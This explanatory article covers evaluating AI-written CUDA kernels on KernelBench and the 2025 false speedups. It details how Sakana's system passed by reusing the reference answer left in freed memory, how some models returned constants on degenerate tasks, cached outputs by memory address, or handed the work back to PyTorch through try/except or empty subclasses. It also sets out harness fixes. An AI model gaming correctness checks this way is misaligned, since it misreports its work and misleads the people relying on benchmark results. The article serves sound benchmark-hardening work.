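# Checking AI-written GPU kernels for correctness after the false speedups of 2025

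## How a generated GPU kernel is checked and timed

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor and does one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Neural networks spend most of their computing time in these kernels, and for years specialist engineers wrote the fast ones by hand. Since early 2025, language models have written them too, and automatic tests check whether each kernel works and measure how fast it runs. Several of the large speedups measured by these tests in 2025 were false, and some of the top-scoring kernels computed nothing. These false results came from a few details of how the tests and the hardware work.

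A graphics processor (GPU) differs from an ordinary processor (CPU) mainly in how much it does at once. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to CUDA, the company's platform for programming its GPUs, a CPU can run a few tens of threads, each as fast as possible, while a GPU runs thousands of slower ones and does much more in total. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes launching a kernel as starting many threads that all execute the same code. In vector addition, the usual first example, each thread works out its own index, reads the number at that index in both vectors, and writes the sum to the same place in the output. Matrix multiplication is much harder to do well because the threads have to share data through small, fast memories, and the best arrangement changes with the GPU model and the size of the input.

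Good kernels are therefore scarce and valuable. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and a version for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs did not appear until two years after those GPUs did. The blog post that first announced the benchmark, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone used more than half a million kilowatt-hours a day. If energy use falls in proportion to running time, a 5% speedup at that scale would save about 25,000 kilowatt-hours a day. The scarcity also affects research, since a new network design can look slower than an old one merely because nobody has yet written good kernels for it.

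The task also suits AI systems unusually well because a program can score the code without anyone reading it. The program runs the code, compares the output with that of a trusted version, and times both. A developer can then generate many attempts and keep the best, or feed the errors and timings back to the model for another try. Ouyang and colleagues found that with a single attempt per task, the model DeepSeek-V3 produced a correct kernel faster than the standard one on 4% of tasks involving three to six operations. With a hundred attempts, it did so on 37%. On the same tasks, another model, DeepSeek-R1, improved from 36% to 72% over ten rounds of feedback.

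But whoever keeps the highest-scoring of a hundred kernels also keeps any kernel that scored high for the wrong reason. Researchers use the term reward hacking for this: raising the measured score without doing the task that the score stands for. It need not involve a wrong answer. Among the patterns listed in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post on the benchmark's revision, is a candidate that contains a new CUDA kernel, never calls it, and has an existing library routine do the work. The output is right and the new kernel is decoration. (The line is blurrier than it sounds. The original prompt allowed models to replace some operations and leave others as they were.)

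### One evaluation in KernelBench

Most of the 2025 cases arose on KernelBench, a benchmark in which each task is a short Python file written with PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The file defines a class named Model, which performs the computation, and a function that generates the inputs. Model is the reference implementation, the trusted and usually slower code whose output a new kernel must match. The language model reads the file and writes a replacement class, ModelNew, which may use any kernels and is called the candidate. A program called the harness compiles, runs, checks and times the candidate.

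One task from the paper multiplies a matrix of 256 rows and 131,072 columns by another of 131,072 rows and 256 columns. The harness proceeds as follows:

1. It fills both matrices with random numbers. The values are new each time, but the shape never changes.
2. It runs the reference on them and keeps the output.
3. It runs the candidate on the same matrices.
4. It compares the two outputs, first in shape and then number by number.
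5. It repeats all this until the candidate has faced five sets of random inputs. One mismatch is enough to reject it.
6. If the candidate has passed, the harness runs each version three times as a warm-up and then 100 times against the clock, and takes the mean of the 100.

The speedup is the reference's mean time divided by the candidate's. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2. Ouyang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the timings was consistently below 3% of the mean.

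The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab deliberately fixed the shape because it wanted specialized kernels that were easy to produce. A kernel that works for one size of matrix can be much faster than one that must work for all sizes. A candidate therefore counts as correct even if it would fail on a matrix of any other size.

No procedure can decide in general whether two programs always agree, so Ouyang and colleagues used random testing. In a small experiment to see how many inputs they needed, they tested 100 generated kernels on 5 inputs and again on 100. Fifty kernels passed every time in both tests, 19 produced wrong values every time, and the remaining 31 did not compile, crashed, or returned output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. For ordinary bugs, this is decent evidence that another 95 inputs add little. But the extra inputs had the same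 shape and came from the same random generator as the first five, so the experiment provides no evidence about other kinds of input. The 100 kernels also had not been selected for their ability to pass. The UK AI Security Institute's *KernelBench* package still defaults to 5 correctness trials and 100 timing trials, though it now also scans a candidate's source code before scoring it.

The 250 scored tasks are divided into three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. Many of these are hard to speed up because PyTorch already runs them with kernels tuned by NVIDIA's engineers. Level 2 has 100 tasks that each chain several operations together. A candidate can save time on these through fusion, which means doing the whole chain in one kernel to avoid slow writes and reads of intermediate results in main GPU memory. Level 3 has 50 complete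 networks, including the image classifier AlexNet and a small language model.

To rank models across tasks, Ouyang and colleagues defined a score named fast_p. For N tasks,

fast_p = (number of tasks whose candidate is correct and has a speedup greater than p) / N

At p = 0, fast_p is the share of candidates that are correct, and at p = 1 it is the share that are correct and also run faster than PyTorch. In February 2025, the best fast_1 from a single attempt was 12% on level 1 and 36% on level 2, both from DeepSeek-R1, and 12% on level 3, from OpenAI's o1.

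A single absurd result distorts fast_p fairly little. If 99 out of 100 candidates tie with PyTorch and one shows a false speedup of 100, the average speedup is 1.99, as if the model had nearly doubled the speed of everything, whereas fast_1 is 1%. But fast_p sets no upper limit on speedup, so a candidate that runs faster than the hardware could possibly allow still counts as a success.

Some large speedups are genuine, so size alone is not a reason to reject a result. For a level 1 task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one, kernels from several models skipped building the diagonal matrix, whose entries are nearly all zero, and instead scaled each row of the other matrix by one number. The resulting speedup of about 13x was genuine because the skipped arithmetic could not have changed the answer for any input.

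### Why the outputs need only be close

Step 4 is difficult because two correct kernels will often give slightly different answers. Computers store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits (about seven decimal digits in the usual 32-bit format). Each addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In the same post, adding one list of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different sums.

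Kernels routinely reorder additions to run in parallel. To add up 100 numbers, a kernel might have five groups of threads add 20 each and then combine the five subtotals. In the matrix task above, every number in the output is a sum of 131,072 products, and a candidate need not add them in the same order as PyTorch. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns that even in PyTorch itself, mathematically identical computations may give results that differ in their bits, and the same operation may give different results on a CPU and a GPU. A harness that required an exact match would therefore reject many good kernels.

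So the harness allows a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as correct. The usual test is the one in PyTorch's *torch.allclose*, which every number in the output has to satisfy:

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol · |reference|

Here atol is the absolute tolerance, a fixed amount, and rtol is the relative tolerance, a fraction of the reference value. KernelBench first set both to 0.01. If the reference value is 2.00, the allowed difference is 0.01 + 0.01 × 2.00 = 0.03, so a candidate value of 2.025 passes and one of 2.04 fails. If the reference value is 0.005, the allowed difference is 0.01005, so a candidate value of 0 passes.

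PyTorch's defaults are far stricter, at 0.00001 for rtol and 0.00000001 for atol. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab deliberately set a threshold it described as generous, so that candidates could use lower-precision arithmetic or a different algorithm. That aim is reasonable, but as the second case above shows, a kernel can pass the test without doing the computation when the correct outputs are all small. It is hard to say which values would be better.

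### Queued work and recycled memory

Timing a kernel is complicated by the fact that the CPU does not wait for it to finish. The CPU puts the job in a queue and moves on, so it can prepare the next job while the GPU is busy. NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution* explains that the launch command usually returns before the kernel has finished, and sometimes before it has started. Someone who reads the CPU's clock just before and just after the launch therefore measures the time it takes to queue the job rather than run it.

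Accurate timing requires synchronization, which means the CPU must wait at some point for the GPU to finish. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017) describes a method that uses CUDA events, and KernelBench also used it. An event is a marker that the program places in the queue with the kernels, and the GPU records the time when it reaches the marker. The harness puts one event before the candidate's work and one after, waits for the second, and calculates the difference between the two recorded times.

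This works as long as there is one queue, but a program may open several. NVIDIA calls such a queue a CUDA stream. Jobs within one stream run in order, but jobs in different streams can run at the same time and in any relative order, unless the program explicitly makes one stream wait for another. Programmers can get this wrong by accident. In an example of faulty code from the PyTorch documentation, one stream fills a matrix with random numbers while a second stream adds them up, and the addition may start before the filling has finished. Timing can also go wrong, because two events in one stream mark the progress of that stream only. The second event can record its time while work in another stream is still running, so a candidate that moves its work to another stream can look much faster than it is.

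Freeing GPU memory with CUDA's own command can force the CPU to wait for the GPU, which the queue is meant to avoid. PyTorch therefore uses its own caching allocator. *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator* (2022) describes how it obtains blocks of memory from CUDA, then splits and reuses them instead of returning them. When a program no longer needs a tensor (PyTorch's word for an array of numbers), the allocator keeps the block and may use it for the next request of a suitable size.

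The allocator does not clear the block first. A program can ask for an array of zeros, but it can also call torch.empty, which according to PyTorch's *torch.empty* documentation returns uninitialized data, meaning whatever was last stored there. Calling it can be a legitimate way to save time. The sample kernel in KernelBench's prompt, for example, starts from an array of zeros and then overwrites every one, so the zeroing is unnecessary. But if the harness has just run the reference, the block may still hold the reference's output, which is the correct answer. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) attributed one implausibly fast result to this.

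These problems matter more because the candidate often isn't isolated from the code that checks and times it. A KernelBench candidate is Python code that contains the kernel as a string, and the harness loads that code and runs it "as if it is a PyTorch operator", in the words of Ouyang and colleagues. In the simplest arrangement, the reference, the candidate and the code that compares and times them all share one process. The candidate then draws from the same memory pool as the reference and can open new streams that the timer does not track. It can also replace the functions the harness uses to read the clock, since Python lets any code in a process redefine functions that other code uses.

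## Correct answers left in memory, February 2025

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported the first case on 14 February 2025. It had built an agent that made up to 300 attempts at each KernelBench task, eight at a time. Whenever one attempt finished, the agent started another from an earlier attempt, chosen partly for its speedup. METR's researchers checked the resulting kernels by hand and found one that was "way too fast". They threw the result out. Their best guess was that torch.empty had given the candidate kernel the same memory that the reference had used, with the correct answer still in it.

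METR's post mentions this in one sentence, in a passage mostly about filtering out unsuitable tasks and solutions. The result hardly mattered for METR's score, which was the geometric mean of the speedups on about 220 tasks. A false 150x speedup on one task would have raised it by about 2%. The same mistake does far more damage when someone publishes the fastest kernels individually, as a company did six days later.

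### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that turns PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then tries to make them faster. The accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), describes four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the PyTorch class as a plain function that takes the network's weights as arguments.
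2. A model translates the function into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel fails to compile or gives wrong numbers, another model call summarizes the error and the first model tries again.
3. An evolutionary search looks for speed. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek propose 40 kernels per task in small batches. Each prompt shows up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest.
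4. An archive of finished kernels supplies examples for related tasks.

A kernel cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours.

Lange and colleagues ran the system on all 250 scored KernelBench tasks. On 186 of them, it produced a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch. The median speedup on those 186 was 1.52x, and a few tasks had speedups above 50x. The announcement emphasized the largest speedups, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quoted its promise of speedups "as high as 10—100x". The project page by Lange and colleagues highlighted speedups of 381x for instance normalization, which rescales each channel of an image to a standard mean and spread, and 147x for multiplying two lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

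Sakana also released a dataset with more than 17,000 "verified" kernels, meaning kernels that had passed its harness. (Even that count looks wrong. In the paper's summary table, the failures at level 3 add up to 3,271, which is the number the table gives for correct kernels at that level. If someone swapped the two columns by mistake, the true total is 16,459.)

The 147x speedup should have raised suspicion. The PyTorch reference for that task multiplies the matrices in full, including the zeros. A kernel that skips all the zeros needs about a sixth of the multiplications, which could explain a speedup of about 6x. The remaining factor of 25 would require the kernel to use the GPU 25 times as efficiently as a library routine that NVIDIA's engineers had tuned for years. Lange and colleagues themselves noted that matrix multiplications were hard to improve.

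### The retraction

Within days, outside users had downloaded and timed kernels. One kernel was about three times slower than PyTorch. An X user, @main_horse, worked out that the system had been bypassing the correctness check.

Sakana agreed in a statement that *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of notes collecting posts from those days, dates to 22 February. The statement thanked @main_horse and said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". Sakana added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologized to its readers, and promised a revised paper. David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, said in a Nikkei Asia story that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the real gains closer to 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1x to 2x. Techmeme summarized the story in *Sakana CEO David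 Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed*.

The revised paper, which still carries the date of 20 February, supports Ha's account of the two headline results. Instance normalization fell from 381x to 4.13x. In the main experiments, the best kernel for the triangular multiplication now reached 0.77x, which is slower than PyTorch. The project page still showed the old figures in November 2025. The page and the revised paper agree on everything else, including 186 successful tasks and the same medians, even though at least one task had gone from success to failure. Someone probably updated only part of one of them.

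The revision also softened the admission by changing "a number of cases" to "a small percentage of cases". In February Sakana said it had made the harness robust against "many of such loopholes", but the revised paper omits "many". Neither text gives a count, so a reader can't tell how many of the 17,000 verified kernels passed this way.

People disagreed at the time about whether Sakana should have anticipated the problem. One critic quoted in *AI CUDA Engineer* complained that the company had announced its results without even intuitive tests. Another poster replied that the harness had used matching outputs as a proxy for matching computations, that an earlier result had slipped through by accident, and that nobody could have detected this except in hindsight. That defense is hard to accept because METR had described the same failure six days before the release, in a post that the revised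 paper cites. Sakana had also encountered a similar problem in its own work. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, an article first written before the retraction, that the company had already discarded some early results because the system was reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

The original announcement's web address now leads to the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a later Sakana paper that introduces a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench.

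### How a kernel passes without computing the answer

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later listed this exploit among the common ones it had seen on KernelBench, under the name "no-op kernels with memory reuse" (a no-op is an instruction that does nothing). It works as follows:

1. The harness runs the reference, which writes the correct answer into GPU memory.
2. PyTorch frees a block of memory that contains the answer, without clearing it.
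3. The candidate asks for an uninitialized output buffer of the same size, and the allocator gives it that block.
4. The candidate's kernel writes little or nothing into the buffer, and the candidate returns it.
5. The harness compares the buffer with the reference's output and finds that they match. It then times a kernel that does almost no work.

Step 2 is a little puzzling, because the harness needs the reference's output for the comparison in step 5. The harness may copy the output to the CPU's memory and free the GPU copy. Porridgeraisin, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, offered another possible explanation by reconstructing the triangular case. The reference computes the full product of the two matrices, then copies the lower triangle into a new tensor and returns that. The harness keeps the returned tensor, but PyTorch frees the full product because it is no longer needed. Since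 the product of two lower triangular matrices is itself lower triangular, the freed product is identical to the final answer.

The appendix of the revised paper includes a kernel for this task that fits the account very well. It creates its output with torch::empty_like, which copies the shape of another tensor and, like torch.empty, leaves the memory uninitialized. The kernel code is written for a two-dimensional grid of threads, each with a row number and a column number, but the launch command starts them in a single line. Every thread therefore gets row number 0, and the kernel fills in only the top row of the matrix.

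Only the first number in the top row of a lower triangular matrix can be nonzero. So the kernel performs just one multiplication, whatever the size of the matrices, and the output below the top row is whatever was already in memory. If this kernel passed the harness, that memory must have held the correct answer. This may well be the kernel behind the 147x speedup, or a similar one, although the paper prints it without giving its speedup.

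Two small matrices are enough to see the effect. Let the inputs be

A = (2, 0; 1, 3) and B = (4, 0; 5, 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The reference computes the product (8, 0; 19, 3), which sits in memory as the four numbers 8, 0, 19, 3. PyTorch frees that block and gives it to the candidate. The faulty kernel computes 2 × 4 = 8 for the first place, writes 0 in the second, and stops. The block still reads 8, 0, 19, 3, and the candidate passes with half of its output copied from the reference by accident.

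Only part of this chain is documented for Sakana's harness. Lange and colleagues state that they loaded each candidate with PyTorch's loader for C++ extensions, which brings the compiled code into the running Python process, and compared its output with the PyTorch reference within a tolerance. They also confirm that there was a memory exploit. Three other details are inferences: the reference ran first, the candidate drew on the same pool of memory, and the leaked block was an intermediate result rather than the final output. The printed kernel's behavior is hard to explain without the first two. The third is based on a forum comment, and a freed copy of the output would explain the facts equally well.

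### A bug that the search rewarded

Clark wrote that the AI system "found a way to cheat the evaluation", and Ha also used the word "cheat". The printed kernel looks more like an accidental error. Its comments describe the two-dimensional layout as a way to use the GPU more fully, and its arithmetic is right for a thread with the right row number. A person could make the same error in the launch command, and the kernel would have failed on a sound test harness.

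The design of the search is enough to explain how such a slip ended up at the top. If one of the 40 proposals for a task contains the bug, the harness marks the kernel correct and measures an enormous speedup. The kernel can then appear in later prompts as the fastest known example, at the end of a list meant to show the models what works. New proposals that copy the bug score well too, and through the archive the kernel could also serve as an example for other tasks. None of this requires a model to understand the trick. A search for speed will settle on the fastest code its test accepts, even if that code does nothing, though Porridgeraisin found it "pretty crazy" that the system had done so.

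Sakana's optimization prompt already told the models to make sure that the kernel returned the correct result, so asking them to be honest would have done little good.

Banning uninitialized buffers would also be a poor remedy, because it would slow down correct kernels. The same appendix includes a correct kernel for the diagonal matrix task that starts with an uninitialized buffer but overwrites every number in it, so the old contents can't affect the result.

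### Checks that would have missed it

Testing on more random inputs doesn't help as long as the reference runs first each time. In a second trial with A = (1, 0; 2, 2) and B = (3, 0; 1, 5), the reference leaves 3, 0, 8, 10 in memory, and the faulty kernel passes again. It would also pass on a hundred inputs, or on inputs with another distribution or shape, because the reference computes a fresh answer for each one.

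A stricter tolerance doesn't catch a kernel that returns the reference's output left in memory, because the error is exactly zero. Rounding usually makes two independent kernels for a large matrix multiplication differ in the last digits, so a perfect match on every number suggests that one output is a copy of the other. A harness could flag such matches for inspection, but it couldn't reject them outright, because any two correct kernels agree exactly on simple operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

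An independent timer would have confirmed the speedup, because the kernel does finish that quickly. Comparing its time with the shortest time the hardware would need for the full computation would have shown that at least the most extreme results were suspect.

Reading the code can work, and METR found its case by inspecting solutions by hand. But the revised Sakana paper states, just above its admission, that the team had "sanity-checked" its top kernels by testing them on a range of inputs and looking for trivial or exploitative code. Testing more inputs could not expose this bug if the reference ran first. The code also looks like a serious attempt at matrix multiplication unless the reader compares the kernel with the line that launches it, which is impractical for 17,000 kernels.

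Sakana may have already collected better evidence. Its system profiled every kernel that passed, including its memory use as measured by NVIDIA's profiling tool, and fed parts of the profiles back to the models as hints for further speedups. A kernel that fills only one row of a large matrix writes far fewer bytes than the output contains, so automatically comparing the two numbers would probably have exposed it.

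### Checks that would have caught it

The easiest remedy is to run the candidate before the reference, so that the correct answer isn't in memory yet. In the second trial above, the candidate could at worst pick up the answer from the first trial. It would then return 3, 0, 19, 3 instead of the correct 3, 0, 8, 10, and the error of 11 in the third place is far beyond any sensible tolerance. The inputs have to be new for each trial, because if the harness reuses the same matrices, the old answer is still correct.

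Running the candidate first creates another problem, though. The candidate could overwrite its inputs with zeros and return zeros, and a reference that then ran on the same inputs would produce the same output. So the harness should give the reference its own copy of the inputs, made before the candidate runs.

Keeping the reference's output allocated protects only that block of memory, which PyTorch won't reuse while it is still in use. If porridgeraisin's reconstruction is right, the harness did keep the output, and the answer remained in the memory freed when the full product was discarded. KernelBench's own harness also keeps the output and runs the reference first, so it has the same weakness on any task where an intermediate result equals the final one. The harness can't easily keep intermediate results allocated, because they exist only inside the reference's code.

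A third approach is to fill the buffer with values that are certain to be wrong before the candidate runs. Programmers call this poisoning the buffer. The natural choice is NaN ("not a number"), a special floating-point value for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison with NaN is false, so one leftover NaN makes the whole output fail. In the example, the faulty kernel would return 8, 0, NaN, NaN. Zeros would be a worse choice because almost half of a large lower triangular matrix consists of zeros, and a kernel that never wrote them would still pass.

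KernelBench candidates create their own output buffers, so the harness can't identify in advance which block to poison. It could instead supply a buffer and require candidates to write into it. PyTorch's documentation for torch.empty also describes a setting that fills new uninitialized tensors with NaN, which a harness could turn on for the correctness test and off for the timing. This setting would catch the printed kernel, but not a candidate that allocates memory directly through CUDA.

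The most thorough way to separate the candidate from the reference is to run them in different processes. PyTorch's pool of recycled memory belongs to a single process, so nothing that the reference frees can reach the candidate through it. The harness saves the inputs to disk, has each process write its output to a file, and compares the files afterwards. If the candidate's process finishes before the reference starts, no correct answer exists anywhere on the machine for it to find. This method is slower because the harness has to start a new process and set up the GPU for every candidate. Emptying PyTorch's cache between the two runs is a weaker safeguard, because it returns the blocks to CUDA, which isn't guaranteed to clear them before handing them out again.

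In terms of the small example, the results are:

| What the harness does | Correct output | Buffer before the kernel runs | Output of the faulty kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference first | 8, 0, 19, 3 | 8, 0, 19, 3 | 8, 0, 19, 3 | passes |
| Reference first, new inputs | 3, 0, 8, 10 | 3, 0, 8, 10 | 3, 0, 8, 10 | passes |
| Candidate first, new inputs | 3, 0, 8, 10 | 8, 0, 19, 3 | 3, 0, 19, 3 | fails |
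| Buffer filled with NaN | 8, 0, 19, 3 | NaN, NaN, NaN, NaN | 8, 0, NaN, NaN | fails |
| Separate process (memory here all zeros) | 8, 0, 19, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | fails |

A check that Wafer, a startup, designed for another problem might also have worked. Wafer found that some kernels on AMD's GPUs failed silently when they requested too much of the fast memory that groups of threads share, and that their output then varied from run to run. It now runs each kernel several times on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. If a harness keeps all those outputs in memory, the allocator must use a different block for each run. The faulty triangular kernel might find the correct answer left in its first block, but every later block would also have to contain that answer for the kernel to pass. However, some legitimate kernels add numbers in an order that varies from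 run to run, and they would fail this test too.

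## Skipped computation and the inputs that missed it, 2025

A kernel can also skip the computation and pass without finding a leftover answer in memory. On some KernelBench tasks the correct output is the same for every input, and on others it varies by less than the tolerance, so writing a fixed output is enough. Running the candidate before the reference doesn't catch this, because the candidate doesn't need the reference's output.

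### Tasks with a constant answer

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It replaces each number x with exp(x) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If the list has only one number, the result is exp(x) / exp(x), which is 1 whatever x is.

In Level 2 task 13, the correct output is the same for every input. The reference performs a transposed 3D convolution (an expensive operation that enlarges a block of data), averages the result over its channels, adds a bias, and applies softmax across the channels. Because the averaging leaves only one channel, the softmax returns 1 everywhere. The reference then applies tanh and multiplies by a fixed factor, so every number in the output is tanh(1), about 0.76, times that factor.

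Sakana's system wrote a kernel for this task with a measured speedup of 123.6x. The code, printed in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, contains all the nested loops of the convolution and averages their results, so someone skimming it would see a complete convolution. But the kernel then writes the constant 1, with a comment explaining that the softmax of a single value is always 1. Nothing uses the result of the loops, so the compiler can delete them, and the speedup suggests that it did.

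*KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a later re-examination of the benchmark, reports that three more level 2 tasks always return zero. Task 83, the simplest to follow, applies a convolution and a normalization, then sets every positive number to 0, and then every negative number to 0.

These tasks produced some of the largest speedups of 2025. The top kernel for task 23 on Sakana AI's leaderboard has a speedup of 128.5x. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write fast GPU code by rewarding it for speed. Their two best level 2 results were 120.3x on task 83 and 31.3x on task 80. Without those two tasks, their level 2 average would fall from 3.55x to about 2.1x. The team's announcement, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), presented the 120x result as its most impressive and listed a "mathematical short-circuit" that skips the whole computation as one of the optimizations.

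The correct output for task 83 is zero for every input, so no test of outputs can reject a kernel that just returns zeros. The output of task 23 is also zero at initialization, but in a trained network it usually would not be. The task ends with GroupNorm, which shifts each group of channels to an average of zero, followed by an average over everything. GroupNorm also has a scale and a shift for each channel, which start at 1 and 0 and change during training. A harness that randomized these weights would catch a kernel that returns zeros. *KernelBench-Verified* overstates the problem by describing the result as zero for any weights.

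### Answers that hardly change

In other tasks, the output depends on the input but is the same for every input the tests use. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. If a harness draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, then x − 2 is always negative and the correct output is always 0. A kernel that always returns 0 passes every such test, even though the correct output for x = 3 is 1.

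Averages over many numbers have a similar problem. Suppose a task computes the mean squared difference between two lists of a million numbers, all drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected answer is 2, and with a million terms the actual answer typically differs from 2 by only about 0.003. KernelBench's original tolerance at that value was 0.03, so a kernel that ignored both lists and returned 2 would pass practically every time.

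A candidate can skip the computation without working out the constant. Li and colleagues found that their model had learned to store each result under the input's memory address and return it when another input appeared at the same address. PyTorch reuses memory, so a new input can easily get the same address as an earlier one. The stored answer is then wrong, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass. The model also learned to shrink settings such as the batch size, which directly reduces the work.

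The third weakness is repetition within a single output. If all the rows of a matrix are the same, a candidate can compute one row and copy it, and most of the measured speedup will come from skipping the other rows.

### Filtering the benchmark

METR had screened KernelBench for these problems before its February 2025 evaluation. It filtered out tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors and the tolerance can swamp the answer. It also filtered out tasks whose outputs varied too little from one random seed to another, and tasks whose outputs were too uniform along an axis. This removed 45 of the 250 tasks. (The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later gave the number as 43.)

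The filters mostly caught formulas that simplify to a constant, such as mean(softmax(x)). The n outputs of softmax add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. The filters also caught activation functions such as relu on inputs outside their useful range, as well as loss functions and averages over large inputs.

METR repaired some tasks instead of removing them. For several, it varied the network's weights so that a stored output from one trial would be wrong in the next. For some of the averages, it randomized the spread of the inputs. In the example of the two lists, doubling the standard deviation raises the expected answer from 2 to 8, so the kernel that always returns 2 fails. METR also changed recurrent networks that carried hidden state from one call to the next to take that state as an explicit input. METR thought that better weights or test inputs could fix many of the tasks it had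 removed, and that some of the tasks it kept were probably still flawed.

Sakana took up the same idea in September 2025, seven months after its retraction, when it introduced robust-kbench. It first ran its new kernel-writing system on the 200 tasks of KernelBench levels 1 and 2, and then excluded every task that met at least one of five criteria:

1. The outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01.
2. The standard deviation of the output is below 0.01 across different seeds for the weights and inputs.
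3. The output is too uniform along its axes.
4. Changing only the input seed changes the output by less than 0.01.
5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, judges that the reference is inefficient or does redundant work.

The average speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x. The paper attributes the higher figure largely to loopholes in KernelBench, but its own tables give reason to doubt part of that explanation. Of the 88 contaminated tasks listed, only 26 meet any of the first four criteria, and the other 62 were included solely on the language model's judgment. A slow reference can inflate a speedup even when the candidate kernel has no fault, so the drop reflects both empty kernels and correct ones that were compared with slow references.

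Two kernels may account for about half of the fall from 3.13x. If that figure is a plain average over the 200 tasks, removing the 123.6x kernel and a 51x kernel lowers it to about 2.3x. The numerical filters seem to have missed at least one bad task. Task 83's output is always zero, so it should have met all the other criteria, but the table lists it only under the fifth.

### The diagonal matrix

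The 51x kernel is for level 1 task 12, the multiplication of a diagonal matrix by a full one. Like the kernels that Ouyang and colleagues described, it scales the rows of the full matrix instead of building the diagonal one. With a diagonal of 2 and 3, for instance,

(2, 0; 0, 3) × (1, 4; 5, 6) = (2, 8; 15, 18),

where the first row has doubled and the second has tripled.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the shortcut needs about 17 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. The speedup is much smaller than the reduction in multiplications because the GPU still has to read and write the full matrices. Ouyang and colleagues had measured a speedup of about 13x for the same shortcut, Sakana measured 51x, and Li and colleagues measured 64x.

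Sakana lists the kernel among its examples of cheating, on the grounds that the reference fails to use broadcasting, PyTorch's way of applying a small array across a larger one. On this view, the speedup comes from a badly written reference and is weak evidence of a system's ability to write kernels. DeepReinforce presents the same shortcut as a discovery its model made on its own. Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is valuable because it can search through many equivalent programs and find one that needs less computation.

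Both sides accept that the output is right for every input, so a correctness test should pass the solution. They disagree about what the speedup measures. Anyone who uses the slow reference in practice would benefit from the change, and finding it takes some understanding of the mathematics. But Sakana's objection is convincing if the speedup is meant to show skill at writing GPU kernels. The CUDA-L1 solution is a single line of PyTorch with no new kernel, and there would be no speedup if the reference had used the same line.

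*KernelBench-Verified* instead excludes the three tasks whose output is always zero, on the ground that returning zeros shows only an analysis of the task description. It keeps tasks whose output depends on the input, even if they require very little computation, so the diagonal task would stay in. Its effect on the overall result can then be limited by choosing a suitable average. CUDA-L1's mean speedup across all 250 tasks was 3.12x, but its median was 1.42x.

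### Kernels that hand the work back

A candidate can also perform the whole computation by calling PyTorch instead of implementing its own kernel. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Kevin*, while training a model to write CUDA kernels by reinforcement learning. Their harness scored an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup. A candidate that only calls the reference's own PyTorch operation is correct and has a speedup of about 1, so it scores about 1.3.

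In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found several ways to avoid writing a working CUDA kernel. It copied the PyTorch code. It wrote a faulty kernel inside a try block, with an except clause that called PyTorch when the kernel failed. It also defined its new class as an empty subclass of the reference class, which inherited the reference's method and left the new kernel unused.

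Baronio and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. The training method compares each attempt with the others on the same task. If the model can't write a working kernel, the attempts that call PyTorch are the only ones with a positive score, and training reinforces them strongly. They switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B, but the problem returned in a subtler form. On tasks with several operations, the model wrote a kernel for the easy ones, such as relu, and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch.

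Their response was a set of text rules. A candidate scored 0 if it contained torch.nn or torch.nn.functional, the parts of PyTorch that hold ready-made network operations. It also scored 0 if it contained the words try or except, or the word pass, which Python uses for an empty class body. The rules are cheap and hard to argue with, though they can reject honest code that happens to use one of those words. (The researchers also found the memory reuse exploit in KernelBench's own harness, and fixed it by running the candidate before the reference.)

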